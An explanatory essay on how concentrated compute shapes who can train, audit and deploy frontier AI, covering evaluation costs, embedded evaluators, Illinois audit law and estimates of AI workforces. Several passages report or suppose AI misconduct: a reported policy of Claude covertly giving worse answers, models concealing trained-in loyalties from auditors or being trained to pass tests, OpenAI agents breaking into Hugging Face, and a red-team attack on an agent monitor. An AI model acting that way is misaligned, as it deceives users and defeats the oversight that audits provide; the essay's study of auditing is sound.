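The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly, even though the frontier looks closed to almost everyone. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Some of the saving comes from cheaper hardware. AI chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The rest comes from algorithmic efficiency, or methods that need fewer operations for the same result. In image recognition, the compute required halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

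Latecomers also avoid much of the exploratory research. Denain and Wu note that latecomers can learn from publications and rumours, study how a leading model behaves, or train on its answers, which is called distillation. Just knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to look. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for distillation. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, about 23 times as much as Z.ai.

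Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models. Its May analysis described open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". SemiAnalysis reports that use of open models rose sharply early in the year, and credits Z.ai's GLM among others. Anyone with enough chips to run such a model can adapt it without paying for the original training.

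The gap in spending ought to produce a much longer delay than four months if efficiency were the only thing helping latecomers. Assume that all developers benefit equally from efficiency gains and keep their budgets fixed. A smaller developer then catches up with the larger one's present level after:

delay = log(ratio of budgets) ÷ log(annual efficiency gain)

Combining the old rates for chips and image recognition gives an annual efficiency gain of about 3.6-fold. At that rate, a 23-fold difference in budgets means a delay of about two and a half years. If both developers also triple their spending every year, the delay falls to about 16 months, still four times Epoch AI's figure. The comparison is rough because the efficiency rates are old, OpenAI makes many products, and Z.ai may not be typical of the best open-weight developers. But it suggests either that copying and shared knowledge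 help latecomers more than falling costs do, or that the usual tests overstate how capable open-weight models are.

If latecomers catch up mainly by copying, they depend on the leaders staying open or failing to keep secrets. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design in 2019 and almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which Claude could give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems, without telling them. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Open-weight models also cost money to train, and their developers could stop releasing them.

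The leading developers' models have often performed similarly. In September 2023 GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers whose models surpassed the original version of GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare answers to real requests. The top model would have beaten the second-ranked one only about 55% of the time. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts" could enter. If so, incumbents' secrets do not keep new developers out, though the cost still may.

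Noahpinion's 2026 essay *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* describes a business dominated by two companies, with Meta and xAI apparently unable to keep up. It also quotes the economist Jason Furman's opposite view, that the leading edge had become "fiercely competitive", and allows that followers may catch up if progress slows. The difficulties of Meta and xAI suggest that a large supply of chips lets a company compete but doesn't ensure that it wins. Meta's frontier division had not much less compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025.

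Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. Chips normally have to exchange results constantly, which favours putting them all in one building. Developers can instead have each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and combine the copies only occasionally. This could help a group that can rent chips in many places but cannot rent 10,000 in one place. It would also make training harder for a regulator to detect.

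Distributed training weakens the advantage of having one enormous site, but leaves the advantage of having more chips largely intact. A training run that needs 10,000 chips in one place still needs at least 10,000 when spread over a hundred places, and more if the slower connections leave chips idle some of the time. Renting them in lots of 64 would take 157 separate rentals. A company with several huge data centres can also use the same methods to join them together.

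### Who reaches new capabilities first

Pilz and colleagues accept that efficiency spreads capabilities, and argue that it need not erode the largest developers' lead. They describe a model's performance as:

performance = f(g(spending))

Here g converts dollars into operations and f converts operations into performance. As chips and algorithms improve, both functions produce more from the same input. A given level of performance then costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. People discussing cheap AI in public tend to notice only the access effect.

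Mosaic claimed a roughly tenfold efficiency gain over two years. In a hypothetical example, before a gain of that size, capability X costs $100 million to reach and a more advanced capability Y costs $10 billion.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Reaches before the gain | Neither | X |
| Budget's worth after the gain, at the old efficiency | $200 million | $20 billion |
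| Reaches after the gain | X | X and Y |

The small developer now has something that only the large one had before. But the large developer, whose budget is still a hundred times as big, has moved on to Y. Y now costs $1 billion and the small developer has $20 million, so it needs another fiftyfold gain to reach Y.

The model makes three simplifying assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues later relax. First, it holds each developer's spending constant, but the largest developers have increased theirs fastest. If the large developer in the example tripled its budget twice while the small one's stayed the same, the ratio between their budgets would grow from 100 to 900. Second, the model gives all developers the same efficiency gains, but large developers often discover new methods first and keep them private. Relaxing either assumption widens the large developer's lead. Third, the model assumes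 that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. Relaxing this assumption helps small developers a great deal, because they can download an open-weight model or pay to use a closed one.

A lead in compute also loses much of its value once a task reaches a performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a hundred times more compute would improve them very little. If most useful work has a similar ceiling, small developers will gradually catch up on everything that matters to most people. Diminishing returns could have a similar effect even without a ceiling.

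In competitive uses, a small advantage can still bring a large reward. A trading program profits from being faster than its rivals, and a lawyer's AI model has to beat the other side's. The Noahpinion essay makes the same point about cybersecurity, where defenders may have to buy models at least as good as the attackers'. These uses matter more for power than tasks such as recognising digits.

A four-month delay also matters more in some fields than in others. A hospital loses little by getting last spring's model, but a bank could lose a great deal if it has to defend itself against a model that can find new flaws in its software. If AI speeds up AI research, the leaders might also use the time to extend their advantage.

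Many developers passed GPT-4 quickly, and anyone who can run an open-weight model can build on something close to the frontier, so the claim that compute concentration excludes most people from capable AI doesn't hold up. A narrower and much stronger claim is that a developer without a very large supply of compute, or a partner willing to provide one, is unlikely to be the first to train a model with new capabilities. Universities and small companies remain shut out of that work, even when they can soon download a model that is nearly as good. A few companies therefore see each new capability before everyone else, and decide what to do with it while nobody outside can reproduce it.

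## Who can audit frontier AI

People who cannot reproduce a frontier model can still check it if its developer gives them access. The simplest check is an evaluation, in which researchers give a system questions or tasks and analyse what it does. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that some evaluations measure capabilities, such as hacking, and others look for bad behaviour, such as lying. An audit, which may include evaluations, examines whether a developer's safety claims are true, or whether it follows its own rules and the law. A replication repeats the work behind a result, for instance by retraining a model, to see whether the result is the same.

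| | Access | Compute | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The ability to query the model, sometimes with its safeguards off | Enough to run the model many times | Researchers who can design tests and spot misleading results |
| Audit | Internal records and employees, plus the model itself for firmer conclusions | Very little for documents, more for testing | People who understand both frontier models and company controls |
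| Replication | Training data, code and methods | Close to what the original work used | Engineers who can run large training jobs |

All three also require the freedom to publish, or the public has to take the developer's word for what the outsiders found.

Auditors can draw firmer conclusions when they have more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that high assurance will probably require access to a model's weights, access to the signals it computes internally, or permission to retrain it slightly. Auditors should also see incident reports, decision logs and accounts of how the developer used its compute. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says that an auditor with too little access can offer only what the profession calls limited assurance. For example, the auditor might confirm that a company has a sensible policy but be unable to tell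 whether the policy works.

Compute concentration most directly prevents outside auditors from replicating frontier training runs. Under the assumptions that put a run of 10²⁵ operations at $22 million, a run of 10²⁶ would cost about $220 million, not including the experiments that led up to it.

### What an evaluation costs

Testing a finished model is far cheaper than training one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) measured the cost of evaluating agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks. The average cost ranged from $13 to over $450, depending on the benchmark, or standard set of tasks. Running one agent through eight benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which is less than 1/200,000 of the cost of the training run above.

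Evaluation costs rise with longer tasks and newer models. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), evaluators used to treat a model like a chatbot and ask it questions. An agent may instead work through hundreds of steps, and the evaluator pays for all of them. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass over one set of software tasks cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three frontier models. One pass is rarely enough, because agents don't behave the same way every time. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for instance, has each agent attempt each of 89 tasks five times, for a total of 445 runs. On a task set that costs $800 per pass, testing ten agents five times each would cost $40,000.

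*The Price of Progress* (2025) calls such costs prohibitive for academic and independent testers, and notes that private firms with more capital have taken over some of the work but don't publish all their findings. The costs are probably prohibitive for a doctoral student, but not for a well-funded research group.

Rare behaviour is where the money really runs out. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the number of runs that gives a tester a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

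runs needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

An auditor needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. At a hypothetical $5 per run, that costs $15,000. For behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs, the auditor needs about 300,000 runs, which cost $1.5 million. A developer whose customers run its model millions of times a day will find the same behaviour in ordinary use if it checks for it.

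The formula also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, which more compute does not ensure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

### The academic compute divide

Universities once did much of this auditing, but even before ChatGPT existed, researchers had begun to worry about whether universities could continue. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities had increased their presence since 2012. It coined the term "compute divide" for the gap between large firms and less prestigious universities.

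*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines the gap in computing power between academia and industry, using a dataset of 650 notable models. Academic laboratories produced around 65% of the most compute-intensive models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. In papers from a leading conference in 2021, teams with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams.

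The same study argues that this will reduce scrutiny. Academics, particularly those with tenure, can criticise a product without risking their jobs, whereas Google reportedly dismissed an employee after she co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. Companies also share less. From 94 papers that presented new models, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that all-academic teams released their code 81% of the time and all-industry teams about 49%. The sample is small, and the effect on scrutiny is inferred from data on who builds models and who shares code.

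Some of this has changed. Academics were already studying models they could not afford to train. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers about such models at the same conference more than tripled in two years. Academics can now examine open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier, and specialist nonprofits do much of the testing of closed models. Besiroglu and colleagues also recommended publicly funded computing for safety research, and legislators have proposed some. Illinois bill *SB3312*, for example, would create a consortium to develop a public cloud called ILCompute. Such a cloud would help a university study open-weight models in depth but would not give it access to the internals of closed ones.

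### Models that outsiders have not seen

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Until it is released, outsiders cannot query it, however much compute they own. If the best open-weight models trail the best released models by four months, and a developer uses a new model privately for three months before release, researchers who rely on open weights are seven months behind the developer's newest model.

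Developers can choose to close this gap. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, access to their most capable internal models. This included the models' raw chains of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem. But an audit describes a particular moment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

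Auditors also need their own AI to get through the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the break-in. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

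The Hugging Face investigation shows that auditors already depend on AI to read the evidence. This is a problem if the system under investigation is more capable than their tools, because it might conceal something that auditors using weaker tools would miss, including a loyalty deliberately trained into it. The investigation does not show that this has happened. The developer could lend the auditors its best model, but they would then be relying on the system they had come to check.

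### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading independent developers, promised outsiders much more access. On the 12th, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI, and the first step of his plan was to embed independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do this too, and spoke of "employee-like access". Both companies later signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside assessment.

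Anthropic has so far done more to keep its promise. In October it announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions. Other partners have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

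In October and November, METR published reviews of two other parts of the August report. It had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports without staff inside the company, so the new reviews are weak evidence of what embedding staff adds.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
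|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves in advance whom they can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
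| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can see much less than an employee can. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

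Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Auditors with limited access can still find problems. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in October.

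### Statutory audits

Companies can withdraw voluntary access, so Illinois has made some access compulsory through its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in the summer of 2026. The Act's main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. From January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, a developer must give the state the full report and publish a summary and a redacted version.

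According to WSGR Data Advisor, the developer must also hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in redacted form. To cover unreleased models, large developers must separately send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Three months is a long time if models improve quickly, but reporting on that schedule is better than waiting for a release.

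The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work. Much of that assessment could rely on documents and interviews, without repeating any tests. TechNet, an industry group, objected that even this would require "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work.

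The maximum penalty of $3 million per violation is less than Anthropic earned in an hour in early 2026. Bad publicity and the threat of further action by the attorney general may deter violations more.

Illinois seems to be the first American state to require annual audits of this kind. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, but Cooley finds no audit requirement in New York's law.

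### Access or compute

Much of this evidence suggests that access limits auditors more than compute does. METR's review of Anthropic's February report found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Finding these flaws took expertise and access to the report's argument, but very little compute. OpenAI has promised Apollo and Transluce the compute they need for their own tests, and a law can compel reluctant developers to lend theirs. One per cent of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 would be $50 million, enough to run the $800 set of benchmarks more than 60,000 times.

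Evaluations and compliance audits depend more on access to the model than on owning chips. An outsider with many chips but no access to a closed model can audit very little, while one with good access can borrow the company's chips. But borrowing makes the auditor dependent on the company being audited, and Marciniak argues that public-interest researchers need enough computing power to test claims independently.

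Money from developers is one threat to auditors' independence. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but does accept access and free use of models. A regulator could collect the money from developers and pay the auditors itself. Illinois already charges large developers towards the cost of administering its AI law, but they still hire their own auditors.

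Developers also influence what auditors test. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and OpenAI agrees the scope of each project with them before it starts. METR can set its own priorities within the OpenAI training run it is examining, but it can't choose a different run. Auditors who work on the developer's machines may reveal which behaviour they are looking for, and the developer could then train its models to pass the tests.

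Someone must also be able to check what a developer or auditor reports about a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify that the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked before OpenAI released the model. The public had only OpenAI's assurance that it had fixed an earlier problem. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. A second team would need similar access to the models to check either result.

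Claims about training are even harder to verify. One claim Apollo will assess is that training did not give OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo can inspect the data and the intermediate versions of the model, but repeating parts of the training under different conditions would be a more direct test. Few organisations outside OpenAI have enough compute to do that at full scale, and most of them are its competitors. Smaller experiments would help, although some behaviour may appear only in large models. A law could require OpenAI to lend the compute for a full repeat, but given the cost, legislators would probably require only a partial one.

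## Who can deploy AI at scale

A developer that has trained a model still needs chips to run it. Today those chips mostly produce answers that a person has to request, check and act on. Doubling the chips gives customers more answers, or faster ones, but no more time to use them. AGI would remove most of that limit because it could do a whole job without someone supervising it, so each extra unit of inference compute would run additional AI workers.

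An AI workforce could also grow faster than any employer has managed to grow a human one. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* points out that companies can double their chips in a year, far faster than the human population could grow.

### Counting AI workers

The number of AI workers that a stock of chips can run is:

N = C × u / r

C is the chips' peak speed in operations per second, u is the share of peak operations that do useful work, and r is the number of operations per second that one worker needs.

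By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI was using about 870,000 H100e for inference at the end of 2025, half its total. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 30% use:

870,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second

The answer then depends on r, which nobody knows for a system that could replace a worker.

| What r measures | r | N |
|---|---|---|
| A common estimate of the human brain's computation | 10¹⁵ | 260,000 workers |
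| A model with 100 billion active parameters writing ten tokens a second | 2 × 10¹² | 130 million streams |

A token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word. Active parameters are the parts of a model used for each token. Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, so the second r is 100 billion × 2 × 10.

The two answers differ 500-fold because the two values of r differ by that factor. The brain estimate is a guess at how much computation the human brain performs, and an AI might need much less or much more to do the same job. Some estimates for the brain are as high as 10²⁰, in which case OpenAI's chips would support only two or three workers. The other value covers only the computation a current model needs to write text, whether or not the text is useful.

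A stream is one copy of a model writing continuously. At ten tokens a second, it writes about as fast as people think in words, which is about 380 words a minute by the estimate Epoch AI uses. But GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour and about 30,000 tokens of thought. A stream would therefore take 3 to 28 hours to finish the task. Since it runs day and night, it does between about a tenth of an employee's daily work and slightly more than all of it. On that basis, 130 million streams are worth 14 million to 140 million workers on tasks the model can do, but adding streams doesn't help with other tasks.

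Epoch AI estimated that the roughly 480,000 H100e OpenAI was using for inference around September 2025 were equivalent to 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It based this estimate on human thinking speed and token counts from software tasks. The brain method gives about 100,000 workers for the same chips. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

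The stream count also rests on an optimistic assumption about hardware. Epoch AI assumes that inference uses 5% to 30% of peak speed, and at 5% both answers in the table would be six times smaller. Chips generating long texts often wait for data from memory, so operations per second are a poor guide to how fast they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that all the world's AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, running a model like the open-weight Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's 870,000 H100e were roughly 5% of the world's stock, enough for 2.5 million to 100 million streams. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its operations per second grew 2.6-fold.

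### Forecasts for 2027 and 2030

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, estimates that a single AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of its AI systems if those systems match the human brain's efficiency by 2030. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times a person's working hours, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

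By the formula, with r at 10¹⁵ and 30% use, a billion copies would need about 3.3 billion H100e for inference, some 3,800 times as many as in the example. If OpenAI's compute kept quadrupling every year until the end of 2030, it would grow about 1,000-fold and support roughly 270 million copies. A government project that pooled the compute of all five leading developers would reach about 940 million at the same rate of growth. That rate would be hard to sustain. The bottom of the range therefore looks possible for a merged project, but the top would need a much smaller r or far more chips than current trends would supply. Still, 270 million workers would be well over a hundred times the staff of today's largest employer.

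Other forecasts predict fewer but faster copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies on 6% of its compute, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei's prediction of "millions of instances" working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed, and they are more useful when each step of a job depends on the one before. However, the *Compute Forecast* depends on large efficiency gains that may not arrive by the end of 2027.

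Epoch AI's more recent *Economic impact of AI* bases its estimate on the supply of memory. It estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once worldwide if they use frontier models, or billions if they use efficient open models. The number of AI workers will therefore also depend on how capable they need to be.

### Selling the labour or keeping it

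Whoever directs this compute can sell the AI workers' labour to customers or keep it for their own use. Using the brain estimate and 30% utilization, one worker needs about 3.3 H100e, which costs about $6.70 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimates that a software engineer is paid $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging. If a company could sell each AI worker's time for $50 an hour but kept 10% of a workforce of 260,000 for itself, it would give up about $11 billion a year in sales. That is less than a quarter of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

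For that price, the company would have the equivalent of 26,000 skilled workers running around the clock as AI. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier developers together have about 10,000 employees. The company could use its AI workers to design weapons, lobby legislators, compete with a customer's business, or do AI research that might extend its lead.

Competition between AI companies would probably reduce the income a company gives up by keeping its AI labour for itself instead of selling it. If rivals undercut one another until AI labour sold for little more than it cost to run, the 26,000 AI workers would bring in only about $1.5 billion a year. So customers would get lower prices, but companies might stop selling to them.

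Epoch AI notes that not every developer can decide how to use the compute that runs its models, because its partners may control some of it. A government with its own data centres would have more freedom than even an integrated company such as Google, because the government wouldn't need the revenue.

Forethought warns that chief executives or officials could demand exclusive use of the best systems, citing security or productivity. It proposes sharing those systems with auditors, legislators and other independent groups, but acknowledges that this isn't enough if only a few people have the inference compute to get the best results. A legislator with a modest budget could use the same model as the head of state but get far less work done with it.

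OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns that AI could compound incumbents' advantages if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents. OpenAI has a commercial reason to favour wide access because it sells those agents, but only as long as selling them is more profitable than keeping them for its own use.

### Restricted release

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute had shown that the model could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks, and find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic at first let only its staff and a few customers use the model, then gave access to partners in Project Glasswing, a scheme to repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase.

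OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September, but in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. It said it would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's announcement said it planned to expand access through a programme called Daybreak.

There were good reasons for both restrictions. Maintainers of widely used software needed time to repair it, and an immediate public release would have given attackers the same tool on the same day. Still, Anthropic used its own criteria to decide which organisations were important enough to protect and which it trusted. No public body had set those criteria or could hear an appeal, and a hospital or foreign government that wasn't a partner had to defend itself with weaker tools.

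In both cases the developer decided to restrict access, not the owners of the hardware it rents. A shortage of chips was not the reason. The two companies could refuse users because the models' parameters stay on machines the companies control, which customers reach over the internet. A company that publishes its model's parameters permanently gives up that power.

A company can also restrict a capability only until someone else has it. About five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, OpenAI had a model that it rated "Critical" for hacking on its own scale. If open-weight models follow about four months later, the lag Epoch AI measured, a restriction like Anthropic's delays wider access by months rather than years. That delay is valuable both to people repairing software and to anyone who wants to use the capability while others lack it.

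### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI, has offered models from OpenAI and others. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Fortune (2026).

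On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the end date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before, including the social network X after he bought it. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of control, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided, about eleven weeks.

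OpenAI may well have meant what it said about the contracts, but its withdrawal from Cursor also hurts a competitor. The consultancy IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as using model access as a competitive weapon to strengthen Codex. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive mattered more, and a contract that allows cancellation doesn't require OpenAI to prove either.

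Cursor was in a better position than most customers would be. It lost its contractual access to future models such as Astra, but its users could still connect to supported OpenAI models with their own accounts. Cursor had already been training a model jointly with SpaceX, which has a large supply of chips. After AGI, a small company that ran most of its work on one developer's AI workers would have neither alternative, and losing that supplier could mean losing nearly its whole staff on eleven weeks' notice.

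### When better answers need more computation

All these workforce estimates depend on r, which may rise. Developers once improved their models mainly by using more compute in training. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, they have also let models compute for longer before answering. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) works out what follows if this becomes the main way to make AI more capable.

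If a model reaches human level only by using 100 times as much inference compute on each task, the chips in the earlier example could run 2,600 workers instead of 260,000. The cost of each would rise from $6.70 to about $670 an hour, more than nearly any employer would pay a person. Ord argues that the first human-level systems might cost more than human labour for a time. If so, researchers could study them, and officials could see them demonstrated, before the systems had much effect.

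That interval might be short. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold cost disadvantage would disappear in just under two years. But Epoch measured performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and costs could fall more slowly for ordinary jobs. Developers could also train a new model to reproduce the results of long computation without repeating it, which would bring r back down.

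Ord's argument also changes the case for open-weight models. If good performance requires a great deal of inference compute, publishing a model's parameters mainly helps those who can afford to run it well. For the same reason, stealing the parameters becomes less attractive to a thief who wants to use the model on a large scale, though someone who needs one dangerous answer could still pay for enough compute to get it. Ord also expects richer users to get better performance, and notes that OpenAI already charges ten times as much for the version of its models that uses the most inference compute. On this view, control of compute would matter even if everyone had the same model.

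Other factors could make deployment less concentrated. A developer whose costs rise with every customer benefits less from its size, which might leave room for smaller companies. Inference could also run in many smaller data centres instead of one huge site, though this would make it harder for a government to track who is running what.

Regulators face a further difficulty, because many AI laws apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute. Ord's first version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

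effective training = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Its training compute would still be well below the thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in European rules and 10²⁶ in American rules.

In February 2025 Ord wrote that greater use of inference compute would "derail" governance by training thresholds. In the October version he wrote that it could undermine these thresholds. The weaker claim is easier to defend because existing methods often stop helping after a certain amount of extra computation, and the most capable models are still likely to be heavily trained ones that also use a lot of inference compute. A training threshold can still identify the leading developers, but it can't guarantee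 that every model below it is harmless.

### What more workers could not speed up

How far compute would yield the ability to act, as the argument's fourth premise holds, depends on what else an AI workforce would need.

Deploying AI at scale also requires data. Ord reports that the internet holds about 30 times as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, but that developers are short of high-quality text. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own examples and check whether they are right. A negotiation or a nurse's judgement is harder to check, and people often take years to learn such skills from experience. Epoch AI suggests that AI workers might learn them faster by pooling what they learn on the job. The company with the most AI workers in use would then collect the most experience.

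Electricity and construction limit how many workers there could be. At OpenAI's 2025 rate of about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, the billion brain-sized workers discussed above would need around 3,600 gigawatts, roughly the world's average electricity output. If chips became about a third more efficient every year, as OpenAI's figures imply for 2024 and 2025, the workers would need about 860 gigawatts by the end of 2030, still more than 400 times what OpenAI had. Large projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a scenario in which each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds a year of delay, so that a trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2035 instead of 2030.

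AI needs robots to do physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which might fall below $1 once factories make them in large numbers. It concedes that building robots that can match people at every task still requires major technical progress. Someone also has to build the factories, and in the meantime whoever holds the compute still needs people to do physical work. A million robots would also be much easier for outsiders to notice than a million copies of a program.

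Many jobs contain steps that can't happen at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory's robots more cheaply. No number of engineers can double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, then repeat the process. A hypothetical ten-year project might need six years of design and four years of trials. A thousand times as many workers, perfectly organised, would cut the design to about two days but wouldn't shorten the trials, so the project would still take about four years. Another thousandfold increase would save only about two more days.

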